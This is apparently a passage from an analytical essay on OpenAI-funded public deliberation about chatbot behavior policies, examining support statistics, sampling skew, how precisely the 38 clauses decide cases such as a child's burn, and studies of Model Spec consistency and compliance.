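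The team had no measure of policy quality, so it is impossible to say how much the expert step improved the policies overall. At the September event, its speaker asked the other teams for one, remarking that it is hard to optimize something you can't measure. The evidence ranking shows that an expert can repair a vague term once someone notices it, but not how many vague terms the experts missed. The final medical policy still uses the phrase "trustworthy medical sources" in its coverage of diet and first aid, where a reader has to assume that the ranking also applies.

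### The second dialogue and the citizens' statement

A new sample of the public, as large as the first, then reviewed the revised policy. Participants read background material and the current text, said whether they supported each section, and wrote down their concerns and suggested improvements. Finally, they gave reasons for and against supporting the policy and voted on each other's reasons.

The facilitators used the feedback to make the policy more representative. Konya and colleagues suggest, for example, looking up the concerns of people who don't support the policy and adjusting the text to address those concerns. They don't describe any edit that resulted, so it is unclear whether this step usually made clauses more or less specific.

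Revision could make a clause more specific or more vague. If people object that they don't know which hotlines the assistant will recommend, the facilitators can add the missing information. If people object that the evidence ranking puts their own doctor last, the facilitators can win them over by removing the ranking, which returns the clause to "trusted sources". They could also keep the ranking and add a clause telling users to discuss the evidence with their doctor. The vaccine policy may contain additions of this sort. One clause has the assistant explain how vaccines meet safety standards, and the next has it address the possible harms.

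The public also contributed the clause that opens all three policies, which says that people should update the guidelines regularly as new issues arise and AI improves. OpenAI reports that the idea came up in the deliberations across different groups of participants and proved popular. It is a sensible request to whoever maintains the policy, but it doesn't tell the assistant how to behave, so a trainer can't use it to choose between two answers.

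The facilitators put together a "citizens' statement", a varied selection of the reasons for and against that most participants agreed with. The format comes from citizens' reviews, in which a representative panel deliberates on a proposal and writes down the arguments on both sides. One such panel reviewed a Massachusetts ballot question on patient safety in 2018. Konya and colleagues concede that their statement may not be as rigorous as one from a citizens' assembly. Participants in the third and last dialogue read the statement together with the final policy before they voted.

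However, the clauses don't include the reasons. A trainer who has only the policy can't tell whether participants wanted links so that users could check the facts or so that the assistant would make fewer mistakes. Those purposes could lead to different answers when the only good source is behind a paywall. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) uses reasons earlier, with a method called Grounded Constitutional AI that generates the principles from people's reasons and values.

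### Who wrote the clause?

By the final vote, a clause could reflect a participant's idea, GPT-4's phrasing, a doctor's ranking and a facilitator's edits. Laws are written in much the same way, and few people object when a civil servant words a bill that elected politicians debate and pass. The mix of contributors matters more when a company presents the result as what the public wants.

OpenAI reports that some participants in the grant program were nervous about using AI to write policy and wanted to know when and how a process relied on it. According to OpenAI, the Collective Dialogues team replied that people still saw the process as legitimate because of human steps such as the selection of clauses and the final public vote.

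In the second dialogues, the team asked participants whether they would trust the process to produce a policy reflecting informed public consensus, and 76% tended to agree. Just before the question, participants read a short account of how the policy was made, which said that "we identified points of consensus and created an initial policy" and that experts then refined it for clarity, consistency and interpretability. The account didn't mention GPT-4, so the 76% is weak evidence of whether people would trust the process if they knew that a language model wrote the first draft.

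The final vote is a better argument that people accept the policy. Voters saw its exact words, including anything GPT-4 and the doctors had added, and could reject any clause. If most people vote for the evidence ranking after reading it alongside the arguments against the policy, it seems fair to say they accept it, whoever thought of it.

Lazar and Manuali think projects like this rely too much on approval after the fact. People who approve one set of statements might have preferred another they never saw. In the medical vote, participants could support the ranking or not, but they couldn't move their own doctor up the list. The process also set no minimum level of support for keeping a clause. The vote measured how acceptable the text was, after the people who prepared it had already decided the choices.

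The two philosophers also object that nobody can inspect how a language model arrives at a consensus statement, and that another run with different random settings would probably give a different one, so a losing minority has less reason to accept the outcome than after an ordinary vote count. They concede that this matters less for how chatbots talk than for how states use force. In Collective Dialogues, GPT-4 only proposed clauses, but a clause it didn't propose could get into the policy only if an expert, a facilitator or someone in the second dialogue thought of it.

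OpenAI's Teddy Lee later described a clearer division of labor in the company's 2024 talk on collective alignment. The public would decide which outcomes and values a model should embody, and experts would then draft the specific behaviors to bring them about. Lee said that mental health experts might know how best to encourage someone to see a therapist, but that it isn't clear they should decide whether the chatbot ought to do so.

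The evidence ranking combines questions for experts with questions for the public. It takes expertise to know that several trials together are usually stronger evidence than one. Placing a professional society above all the published research is partly a decision about whom to trust, and the participants who disagreed about the CDC and the AMA had views on that. Much of the detail that makes a clause usable may be similarly mixed, and a process that leaves all of it to experts will also give them some of the public's decisions.

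Company staff can also make the final decision. In 2025 OpenAI gathered input from more than 1,000 people, turned it into guidelines, and reviewed those internally before updating the Model Spec.

Aligned's users rated each proposal after an AI system had reworded it, so the ratings apply to the wording that ends up in the constitution. In Collective Dialogues, by contrast, a draft's initial score came from an answer that said something slightly different, and the public didn't vote on the draft itself until the later dialogues. Energize AI's *Aggregation Module* (2023) admits to the constitution every guideline that passes its fixed thresholds for ratings and support, without a facilitator picking them by hand, so the main decisions were how to set those thresholds and how to instruct the AI that did the rewriting.

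At the September event, someone asked Aligned's team how it would answer a person who complained, "I did not vote for these principles!", and whether a different AI model would have led to substantially different results. The notes give the team's answer as "fully open / open source". Open code lets outsiders check how the platform counted the ratings, but the aggregation code starts from guidelines already on the platform, after the AI has reworded them. Outsiders therefore can't use it to see what a proposal originally said or how another model would have reworded it.

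## Measuring support for the finished text

In the third dialogue of each run, Konya and colleagues put the final policy to a new and larger sample of the US public. They recruited 1,000 people per policy, and about 90% finished. Participants read about the issue and how the team had made the policy, then read the policy with the citizens' statement. They voted on each clause, then on the whole policy. Since everyone could vote on the same dozen or so clauses, the team no longer had to predict missing votes.

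### The three votes

Overall support is the share of all participants who approve a clause or a whole policy. Bridging support is the lowest approval in any of the 19 demographic groups the team measured. These groups were defined by age, gender, religion, race, education and political party, and each had at least 100 members.

| Policy | Overall support | Bridging support | Least favorable group | Most favorable group |
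|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% | Women, Black participants, nonreligious people and those with a high school education or less (tied) | People aged 45 to 54 and college graduates (tied at 81%) |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% | Religious people who are not Christian | People aged 18 to 24 (86%) |
| Vaccines | 78% | 72% | Republicans | Democrats (87%) |

Each run took about two weeks. Recruiting participants cost $12,000 for the medical policy and a little under $10,000 for each of the others. GPT-4 compared every clause with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found no conflicts, though it classified most pairs of clause and right as unrelated.

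With about 900 complete responses, the overall figures have a margin of error of roughly ±3 points. The group figures are less certain. The least favorable group in the vote on wars had just over 100 members, so its margin is about ±8 points. Because bridging support is the lowest of many group figures, it probably looks slightly worse than it is, as it does for single statements.

The team chose vaccines as a stress test because the subject divides Americans politically. The 15-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is too large to be chance, but nearly three-quarters of Republicans approved the policy. OpenAI later wrote that "all policy guidelines" from the process had over 72% support across Democrats, Independents and Republicans. That is roughly true of each of the three policies as a whole, but it can't be true of every clause, because some got only 63% or 64% support from the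 whole sample.

### Aligned's 93%

Shaotran and colleagues report a higher figure for Aligned, with 93% overall support for its 30 guidelines in tests with 680 people. Aligned admits a guideline only if at least 80% of its ratings are "helpful", so the average for admitted guidelines can't fall below 80%, and it would be 90% if they were spread evenly between 80% and 100%. If the 93% is an average of this kind, most of it follows from the entry rule.

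Chance pushes the figure up further, because Energize AI's code requires only five ratings. If 70% of all users would rate each of many proposals "helpful", and five random people rated each one, just over half of the proposals would get four or five "helpful" ratings and pass the 80% condition. Those that passed would average 86% in the ratings, although their real approval is 70%. The effect shrinks as ratings accumulate, so its size for Aligned depends on how many ratings the 30 guidelines had.

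A vote by people who had no part in choosing the guidelines would avoid both problems. Collective Dialogues held such a vote, so its 75% to 81% is better evidence of public support than Aligned's 93%.

### Correcting for enthusiasm about AI

The Collective Dialogues samples resembled the US population in age, gender and party, but not in their attitude to AI. Konya and colleagues compared their participants with those in Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, a 2023 survey of 11,201 adults. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, while members of Prolific, a website for online studies, sign themselves up. People who do so are probably more comfortable with technology than most, and OpenAI reports that other grant teams also found their online recruits optimistic about AI.

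This matters because attitude to AI strongly predicted how people voted on the medical policy:

| Attitude to AI | Share of US adults (Pew, 2023) | Share of sample | Support the policy | Unsure | Oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly excited | 10% | 31% | 87% | 8% | 5% |
| Both in equal measure | 36% | 43% | 78% | 13% | 9% |
| Mostly concerned | 52% | 26% | 54% | 19% | 27% |

Overall support is the average of the three support figures, weighted by the size of each group. With the sample's proportions, this gives the reported result:

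0.31 × 87 + 0.43 × 78 + 0.26 × 54 ≈ 75

With Pew's proportions it is lower:

(0.10 × 87 + 0.36 × 78 + 0.52 × 54) / 0.98 ≈ 66

Dividing by 0.98 excludes the 2% of Pew's respondents who gave no answer. The same calculation raises opposition from about 12% to 18% and the unsure share from 13% to 16%. The medical policy would still have a clear majority, but about a third of the public would not support it.

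Konya and colleagues reported the skew and wrote that true support could be as much as 10% lower in the medical vote, where the skew was largest. They say their calculation assumes that Pew's figures are exactly right, that opinion had not changed since Pew's survey, and that attitude to AI is the only thing that needs correcting. It also assumes that worried people on Prolific vote like worried people elsewhere.

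The team's third assumption can be partly checked. The sample also had too many people whose education ended with high school and too many nonreligious people, and support for the medical policy was below average in both groups. Correcting for education alone raises support by about 1.5 points, and correcting for religion alone raises it by about the same amount. The two corrections can't simply be added because the traits overlap, but they suggest that the 66% support figure may be slightly too low.

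*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 37% were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. With those proportions, support is again about 66%, assuming people with each attitude would still vote as they did in 2023.

The correction affects bridging support more. The team grouped people by demographics but not by attitude to AI. If it had also grouped them by attitude to AI, the medical policy's bridging support would have been 54% instead of 70%. The least favorable group would have been one that, according to Pew, includes more than half of American adults. Even in that group, twice as many people supported the policy as opposed it. Konya and colleagues point out that their general measure of representation works with any set of groups,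 including groups that software finds from voting patterns, so they could have scored the policy using groups based on attitude to AI. Attitude to AI seems at least as relevant a division as age for a policy about AI.

### Approving a package

A participant who approves a policy doesn't necessarily approve everything in it. The medical policy had 75% approval, and support for its eleven clauses ranged from 63% to 81%. If people had decided on each clause independently, about 3% would have approved all eleven, which is the product of the eleven figures.

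The independence assumption is unrealistic, since someone who likes one clause will probably like the next. The real share of participants who supported every clause could be much higher than 3%, but it can't be higher than 63%, because only 63% approved the least popular clause. At least 12 in every 100 participants therefore supported the policy without supporting all of its clauses. The minimum is 14 for the vaccine policy and 5 for the policy on wars, and the actual numbers are almost certainly larger. The average participant in the medical vote supported about eight of the eleven clauses, however the votes were distributed.

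Someone who dislikes three clauses may still reasonably prefer the policy to whatever a company would write alone, just as voters accept party platforms and union contracts they partly dislike. But the 75% support for the whole policy doesn't measure support for any particular instruction. If a trainer's choice between two chatbot answers depends on one clause, the relevant figure is the support for that clause, which may be 12 points lower.

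A vote on the whole policy also can't show which clauses people would gladly trade away. Someone who supports the policy only for its emergency clauses and someone who finds the whole policy barely acceptable each count as one vote in favor.

### A vote without a rival text

Participants voted on only one version of each policy. They could approve it, oppose it or say they were unsure. The 75% support is hard to interpret without an alternative for comparison, because a different set of eleven reasonable clauses might also have got 75%, or 85%.

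Bell and colleagues compared two constitutions of ten principles each. One came from their own method, which starts from people's reasons and values, and the other from an older method that infers principles from the answers people prefer. Fifty participants rated individual principles from both on a five-point scale. When rated for use in governing AI in the United States, the older method's principles averaged 4.44 and the newer method's 4.39. The older method's principles scored slightly higher on every measure, though most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

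Another 51 people read both constitutions in full and chose between them. Forty preferred the newer one for governing AI, ten preferred the older one, and one had no preference. They most often cited factual accuracy as their reason. One participant explained that only the newer constitution dealt with false or harmful information. But when people rated the principles individually, the one on factual accuracy ranked tenth out of twenty. High ratings for single principles did not indicate which constitution people would choose, apparently because readers who see one principle at a time can't notice what is missing.

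The samples were small, and the two constitutions differed in subject matter as well as wording, so the experiment doesn't establish whether people prefer specific text to vague text. The same design could have tested this in the medical vote by showing half of the participants the policy with its ranking of evidence and the other half a version that only said "trusted sources". With about 450 people in each half, a difference of more than 6 points would be unlikely to be chance. The result would have shown how much support the detail gained or lost. Without it, nobody knows whether a vaguer medical policy would have been more popular, or a stricter one equally popular.

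The final vote also didn't require participants to take a side on any tradeoff, though they had weighed tradeoffs in the first dialogue. For example, one medical clause has the assistant ask immediately, in unclear situations, whether the user's life is in danger. An assistant that asks readily will catch more heart attacks but also alarm more people with indigestion. Participants could approve the clause without considering how many false alarms would be too many.

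Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their process is designed to find consensus and doesn't directly handle questions where people disagree but someone still has to decide. For those questions, they suggest replacing the bridging score with a plain count of approvals or something more nuanced. That would let divisive ideas into the draft, but the final vote would still lack a comparison unless the team included a second draft.

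### Why support rose during the session

In some of the final dialogues, the team asked people whether they supported the policy both before and after they voted on its clauses, and support rose every time. Konya and colleagues treat this as basic evidence of deliberation, in which people should change their minds as they learn more. They found a similar rise in the first and second dialogues, where more people said afterwards that the public has useful insights for guiding AI assistants.

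Reading the clauses closely may well have reassured people who had been wary of the policy as a whole. But someone who has just approved eight of eleven clauses may also feel it would be inconsistent to reject the whole policy. Others may have become used to the text. A control group could have separated these explanations by answering the question twice with an unrelated task in between.

The order of questions affects the headline figures too. In the team's outline for the final dialogue, the vote on the policy comes after the votes on the clauses, so the 75%, 81% and 78% are probably the later and higher figures. They measure support among people who have spent part of an hour on the subject with the same background material and list of arguments, which most chatbot users will never do.

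The team would answer that it set out to measure informed opinion, and that a snap judgment on an unread policy is worth little. That is a fair defense, but it means the result depends on the quality of the information participants get. To improve that information, Konya and colleagues propose longer sessions where participants can question experts, or chatbots that teach each participant individually. They concede that the process reaches only people who are online and reasonably skilled with technology, and suggest in-person help or voice calls for others.

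### The people who lost the vote

In each Collective Dialogues session, a few people opposed restricting what AI assistants may answer. They were outvoted, and according to OpenAI they strongly disagreed with the outcomes. An approval vote doesn't measure how strongly people object, so someone who finds a policy outrageous counts the same as someone who finds it slightly annoying.

Inclusive.AI, another of the ten grant teams, instead gave participants voting tokens to spread over many statements, with more on those they cared about. OpenAI reports that people considered voting methods fairer and more democratic if they showed how strongly voters felt and gave everyone an equal say. Tokens would have let the opponents of restrictions show how much the issue mattered to them, but they would still have lost if the majority cared too.

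*Living constitutions* proposes to keep such disagreements in the document. Drafters would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that readers could see which parts a lasting minority rejects. A medical clause with 63% support might be marked "contested". That label would be accurate and useful to whoever revises the policy next, but the assistant would still have to choose how to answer the user.

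After the final dialogues, 82% of participants tended to say that they would trust the process. Average support for the three policies was 78%, so at least a few of those who didn't support a policy seem to have trusted the process anyway. Konya and colleagues add that many established ways of making decisions have far more limitations than theirs. The established way to produce chatbot guidelines is for company staff to write them, which gives people who disagree no vote.

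### How long the result lasts

OpenAI reports that many of the grant teams found that public opinion changed often, "even day-to-day", but gives no figures. Some of the change may be sampling noise. If two samples of 1,000 people voted on the medical policy on consecutive days, their results could easily differ by 3 or 4 points even if nobody had changed their mind. Konya and colleagues held only one final vote per policy, so it is unclear how stable the 75% was, even in 2023.

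OpenAI concludes that a process should be thorough enough to find deeper values that rarely change, and sensitive enough, or repeated often enough, to detect real shifts in opinion. Participants in Collective Dialogues seem to agree that guidelines need revisiting, since the clause asking for regular updates averaged 85% support across the three policies. Each run takes about two weeks and costs around $10,000, so a large AI company could easily afford to repeat the vote every year.

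A repeat would need to measure support by group as well as overall. Pew's overall figure for concern about AI was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, but McClain and Park show that concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. If support for the medical policy still follows attitude to AI, it may have fallen among the young and risen among the middle-aged while staying the same overall. Bridging support depends on the least favorable group, so it could fall even if overall support did not change.

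## Testing whether the clauses decide real cases

Konya and colleagues published the full text of all 38 clauses in the three Collective Dialogues policies, with the support for each, so anyone can test whether the clauses settle a given case.

### Four questions and two readers

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, describe a tool that searches OpenAI's Model Spec for contradictions. It first breaks the document into rules. Each rule has a precondition (when it applies), a postcondition (what the model must then do) and an authority level, which settles many conflicts. The tool also attaches any exceptions and worked examples from elsewhere in the document. The same breakdown suggests four questions to ask about a clause:

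- In what situation does it apply?
- What must the assistant do or avoid?
- What are the exceptions?
- Which clause wins if another one points the other way?

A clause can answer all four questions and still be vague. "In an emergency, act responsibly unless that would be inappropriate" has a situation, an action and an exception, but it settles almost nothing. A useful second check is to show two readers the same request and answer, and ask each whether the answer complies with the clause.

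OpenAI sets nearly the same standard for the Model Spec. Except in borderline cases that require judgment, one reader should be able to write an answer to a realistic prompt and another should be able to tell whether it complies with the spec. OpenAI says "Be honest" falls short of this standard because it is a good value but "not a complete decision procedure". Two trainers who value honesty could still disagree about whether the assistant should volunteer that a user's poem is bad.

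Neither check measures whether a clause is wise. Two readers would always agree on how to apply a clear but harmful rule, such as one requiring the assistant to answer every medical question with "aspirin".

### A scale from principle to drafted rule

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) offers a scale for grading how usable a text is. Habermolt is an online platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users and settle on a consensus statement. The researchers had two AI models rate each statement's "actionability" from 1 to 5 to assess whether a policymaker could draft from it.

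The scale was written for public policy. A level 4 statement needs a specific actor, a specific action and at least one binding detail. The scale's example requires AI providers to publish documentation within 30 days of a release, with a yearly independent audit. A level 5 statement reads like legislation, with named bodies, dates and remedies.

Much of that doesn't fit a behavior guideline. The actor is always the assistant, deadlines rarely matter within a conversation, and the developer enforces the rule through training. In an adapted version, the four questions can replace the actor, the deadline and the remedy:

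| Level | Original scale, for public policy | Adapted scale, for AI behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pure principle | A value that hardly any plausible answer would violate |
| 2 | Direction without specifics | A kind of behavior, with readers left to decide what counts |
| 3 | Concrete recipe with a missing ingredient | A requirement readers can check, but an important term, limit or exception is missing |
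| 4 | Commitment ready to implement | A clear situation and action, so that two readers would agree on most ordinary cases |
| 5 | Drafted policy | The same as level 4, plus exceptions and a rule for conflicts with other clauses |

Ratings on such a scale are rough. When Low and colleagues used an earlier prompt that didn't describe the levels in detail, 95% of one AI judge's scores were 2. Even with the detailed prompt, the two judges' average scores for one set of statements were 3.9 and 2.9.

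### Rating the 38 clauses

The ratings in this section are the author's own judgments on the adapted scale, not results from any study. Where a clause has several parts, the rating applies to its main instruction. Of the 35 clauses left after setting aside the three requests for regular updates, 16 rate a 4, 14 rate a 3 and five rate a 2. Twelve of them show the range:

| Clause, in short | Policy | Support | Rating | Reason |
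|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always suggest consulting a medical professional | Vaccines | 94% | 4 | "Always" settles when, but not what to do if the user asks the assistant to stop |
| Be open about information sources, with links | Vaccines | 92% | 3 | An answer without links fails, but it's unclear which claims need one |
| Don't produce fake news, evidence or leaders' statements about conflicts | Wars | 91% | 4 | Covers text, images, video and data, with no exception for fiction or teaching |
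| Don't help with violence | Wars | 90% | 3 | Bars combat tactics that "could potentially" help someone do harm, which might include military history |
| Strive for a balanced overview of a conflict | Wars | 84% | 2 | Readers decide whose viewpoints to include and how many |
| Offer general advice on healthy living | Medical | 80% | 2 | Doesn't settle when to offer it or how general it should be |
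| Help the user call emergency services if life is in danger | Medical | 79% | 4 | One clear condition and one clear action |
| Prefer medical journals if a drug company contradicts them | Vaccines | 77% | 4 | Settles which of two sources wins |
| Answer health questions that might relate to a vaccine | Vaccines | 68% | 2 | Almost any health question "might relate" |
| In unclear situations, ask at once whether it's an emergency | Medical | 67% | 3 | The question to ask is exact, but the threshold for asking is not |
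| Rank medical sources in a fixed order | Medical | 64% | 4 | Five types of evidence in order, though not which societies count |
| No diagnosis or treatment advice, only information from trusted sources | Medical | 63% | 3 | The line between information and advice is missing |

No clause rates a 1 or a 5. Nearly all of them rule out some answer that a chatbot might plausibly give, so the policies contain few platitudes in the strict sense. The clause closest to a 5 is a medical one that forbids the assistant to suggest that a user may be dying, except when urging the user to call emergency services. Even with that exception stated, two readers could disagree about whether the assistant may give survival statistics to a cancer patient who asks for them.

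Support hardly varies with the rating, averaging 81% for the clauses rated 4, 80% for those rated 3 and 79% for those rated 2. A second reader would probably move several clauses up or down a level, which could easily reverse differences this small. Low and colleagues found a tradeoff between representativeness and actionability in Habermolt's statements, but these 35 clauses don't show one.

Adding detail may still reduce support, since divisive details, such as a rule to rely on the CDC, had mostly dropped out before the vote.

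Comparisons between policies also need care, because a clause's figure partly reflects which vote it was in. The clause asking for regular updates has almost the same wording in all three policies, yet it got 74% in the medical vote, 92% in the vote on wars and 88% in the vote on vaccines. The clause ranking medical evidence got 64% in one policy and 73% in another. The least popular clause on wars, at 76%, had more support than seven of the eleven medical clauses. For some reason, participants in the medical vote were harder to please.

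Support for a clause seems to depend more on its content than on its precision. The most popular clauses have the assistant disclose something or hold back. In the vaccine policy, admitting the limits of AI got 95% support, referring people to a professional 94% and linking to sources 92%. In the policy on wars, five clauses against endangering individuals, enabling violence, arguing for violence, faking news and leaking military secrets got between 88% and 94%.

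The four least popular medical clauses either specify which sources to trust or have the assistant take an active part in an emergency by questioning the user or explaining treatment such as CPR. The clause on conflicting vaccine research, which has the assistant present several perspectives, also got only 64% support.

A few clauses break this pattern. Helping someone call emergency services is an active role, and 79% approved it. Two clauses that have the assistant hold back got comparatively low support, with 72% for the one on fatal diagnoses and 76% for the one on graphic content. They may be less popular because they keep information from the user, whereas most of the popular restrictions protect other people.

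The medical policy also allows a rough comparison between a detailed clause and a vague one. The clause ranking sources got 64%, and the clause with the undefined phrase "trusted sources" got 63%. If detail put people off, the ranking should have done worse. But the second clause also forbids treatment advice, and some people may have voted against it for that reason.

### A child's burn

Suppose a parent writes that their three-year-old touched a hot pan, has a red patch the size of a coin on one palm and won't stop crying. The parent asks what to do. Several medical clauses apply:

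| What the assistant has to settle | Relevant text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to ask if this is an emergency | Ask at once in "unclear situations" that may be emergencies | Readers may differ |
| Whether to tell the parent to cool the burn under running water | Offer basic first aid for minor injuries, but give no treatment advice for general medical inquiries | Conflict |
| Whether to recommend a home remedy that a medical society advises against | Medical society guidelines come first | Decided: no |
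| Whether to add that it isn't a medical professional | Always | Decided: yes |
| Whether to give a dose of a children's painkiller | No clause deals with medicines for children | Silent or forbidden, depending on whether this counts as treatment advice |

Most people would settle the conflict in favor of first aid. The first-aid clause covers exactly this kind of situation and would be pointless if the assistant couldn't follow it. Lawyers similarly let a specific provision override a general one. A reader could also argue that a question about one child's hand isn't a "general" medical inquiry. But the policy contains neither argument, so a strict trainer could mark down an answer that tells the parent to cool the burn and reward one that only links to a web page about burns.

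Xie and colleagues' definition makes the problem precise. Two rules with equal authority are inconsistent if

there is a situation s in which both preconditions hold, P₁(s) and P₂(s), and no answer can satisfy both postconditions, Q₁(s) and Q₂(s)

after taking the surrounding text into account. Here P₁ is that the user has a general medical inquiry and Q₁ is that the assistant gives no treatment advice. P₂ is that the injury is minor and Q₂ is that the assistant offers first aid. The clauses contradict each other only if first aid counts as treatment advice. One added sentence, stating that it doesn't, would remove the conflict, and it would probably cost little support because 75% of participants approved the first-aid clause.

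The gap in the painkiller case is harder to fix. A parent at home at night would find it useful to be told a dose, but the right dose depends on the child's weight, and a mistake could be dangerous. Some voters would want the assistant to give the dose printed on the package, and others would want it to refuse. The public never decided between these, so whoever fills the gap has to.

### One side's account of a war

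Suppose a student preparing for a class debate asks how the Russian government justifies its invasion of Ukraine. The student wants only that side because a classmate is presenting the other.

The policy on wars decides part of the answer. The assistant has to link to its sources, remind the student that it can make mistakes, and add the legal context, including relevant rulings and declarations. These would presumably include the UN General Assembly's 2022 demand that Russia withdraw, so the answer can't be entirely one-sided, whatever the student asked for.

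The clauses conflict on the justification itself. One calls for "varying viewpoints with direct quotes", and the obvious quotes come from the Russian president's speeches. Another directs the assistant to avoid "politically affiliated sources", which surely include a president's speeches. A third forbids persuasive arguments that justify violence, even if the user wants them for both sides, and a government's reasons for going to war are meant as exactly such arguments.

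The third clause probably exists to stop the assistant from making such arguments itself, and an answer could attribute every claim to the Russian government. But the clause doesn't distinguish between making an argument and reporting one, so two readers could disagree on whether to pass an answer that quotes the speeches and then adds other viewpoints.

Small changes to the request make the policy much clearer. If the student wants a realistic new speech in the president's voice, the clause against fabricated statements by world leaders rules it out. If the student asks why Germany went to war in 1914, the clause on historical conflicts applies, and the assistant should share all relevant information and put each side's views in context. The policy doesn't specify how old a conflict has to be to count as historical.

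The policy also leaves open how much the student's wishes matter. The student has openly asked for one side and has a good reason, but none of the 15 clauses gives a general rule for when a user can change how the assistant behaves.

### Comparing several readers

Konya and colleagues describe their policies as closer to readable guidelines than to intricate technical policies. They suggest holding extra dialogues just for definitions, edge cases and loopholes to get the tighter language that direct use often requires.

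They also propose two ways to measure the quality of a policy. The first is to compare the clauses with one another, using the same tool that compared each clause with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That would take only 55 comparisons for the medical policy and 226 for all three policies. This method might well find the conflict over first aid, but it would be more likely to miss the problem with the president's speeches, which becomes obvious only when someone makes a particular request. Xie and colleagues' tool is better suited to such cases because it has to produce a concrete situation before it reports a contradiction.

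Konya and colleagues' second proposal is to measure ambiguity by comparing how human raters interpret the policy across cases, though they didn't do this for their three policies. A team could collect 50 realistic requests, write two answers to each, and ask people who had no part in drafting the policy whether each answer complies. The requests on which raters disagreed would show the team which words to fix.

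Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) made a comparison of this kind for the Model Spec in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, using AI models as raters. They gave three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the complete document along with user requests and the answers of OpenAI's models. Each rater classified each answer as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Any two raters agreed about 70% of the time.

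Some of that agreement would happen by chance, since raters who often choose "compliant" will often match. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. The researchers report a kappa of 0.42, which implies that chance alone would produce about 48% agreement:

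(0.70 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.42

With agreement this moderate, the results can depend heavily on how the raters' judgments are combined. Among the requests that OpenAI's models answered most differently, all five models broke the spec 9.7% of the time if the raters decided by majority vote, and 49.4% of the time if one rater's objection was enough.

Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to set two values against each other, which made them harder than everyday ones. In one, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting promising that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Readers would presumably agree more often about ordinary requests. Some of the disagreement may also come from the AI raters' habits rather than the spec's wording, but the researchers attribute much of it to different interpretations of the spec's principles.

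### How the Model Spec handles the same problems

The Model Spec is far longer than the Collective Dialogues policies. Xie and colleagues counted 405 rules in it. It also has an order of authority and worked examples, both of which the public policies lack.

The October 2025 version from OpenAI (2025) sorts instructions into five levels. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules, which OpenAI can vary between products, come second. Instructions from developers who build on the model come third, followed by instructions from users and then guidelines that context alone can override. If two root principles conflict, the model should default to inaction. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list further revisions of the document in December 2025 and August 2026.

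This order settles many conflicts that the public policies leave open. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) gives the example of a bot whose developer requires it to always reply with a single haiku. If a user asks for three haikus to choose from, the bot should write only one, because developers rank above users. The order would also help with the student's request. OpenAI treats objectivity as a default that a user can override with an explicit instruction, so the student could ask for one side.

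It can't settle a conflict between rules at the same level. Of the 405 rules, 190 are root rules. Xie and colleagues' tool flagged 13 possible contradictions between rules with equal authority, and the researchers confirmed five by hand. In one, a user asks for comments on code that contains a syntax error, and wants only code back. A rule on editing forbids the model to change anything the user didn't ask it to, while a rule on formatting requires that code normally be runnable. The model can't follow both, just as the assistant can't both offer first aid and avoid all treatment advice. The researchers reported the contradictions to OpenAI, which responded positively and began discussing them internally.

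The worked examples usually pair a compliant answer with a noncompliant one, often for a hard request near the boundary of a rule. None of the 38 Collective Dialogues clauses comes with a sample answer. A single pair of sample answers about a burned hand would have settled the first-aid question without changing the clauses.

Even with these aids, OpenAI called the Model Spec "inherently underspecified" when it compared the Spec with survey participants' preferences. Its example was the statement that the model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. If someone asks for an essay in favor of abolishing income tax, one reader might expect a passionate argument and another a cautious summary of what supporters believe.

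Guo and Wolfe had the same difficulty when they built OpenAI's own test of whether its models follow the spec. The test has 596 short conversations covering 225 important passages. Each conversation has a short note explaining to the AI grader what compliance means in that case. They write that the spec should "theoretically" be enough without the notes, but in practice the notes made the grading more accurate.

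Legal theorists have long argued that general wording can't settle every case ahead of time. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges and describes how a legal rule gets its full meaning as courts apply it to a variety of cases. It cites the philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who argued that regulating the future is hard because lawmakers don't know what situations will arise and haven't fully decided what they want in them. The painkiller question shows both problems, since apparently nobody raised it and it isn't clear what the voters would have chosen.

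### Whether models follow such documents

A clause that decides a case still has to change what the model does. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against published sets of rules. For each rule, a language model wrote test requests, and the researchers kept 20. AI judges then decided whether each answer complied.

On average across three judges, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the Model Spec 74% of the time, though the paper's introduction gives 79%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 64%, but it was tested on 2022 rules for Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot, so its score is a poor test of whether Google's models do what the company intends.

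Guo and Wolfe report that compliance on OpenAI's own test rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and that GPT-5.4 Thinking, a later model, scored 87%. These figures aren't comparable with SpecEval's because the requests and the grading differ. OpenAI used one of its own models as the grader and gave it the notes to help.

Flaws in the text can also cause a low score. One of two Model Spec rules that Ahmed and colleagues contrast asked for refusals of about one sentence, with a brief apology and no preaching. They found it straightforward to evaluate, and most models apart from OpenAI's did badly on it. This result is useful because a developer knows exactly what to fix.

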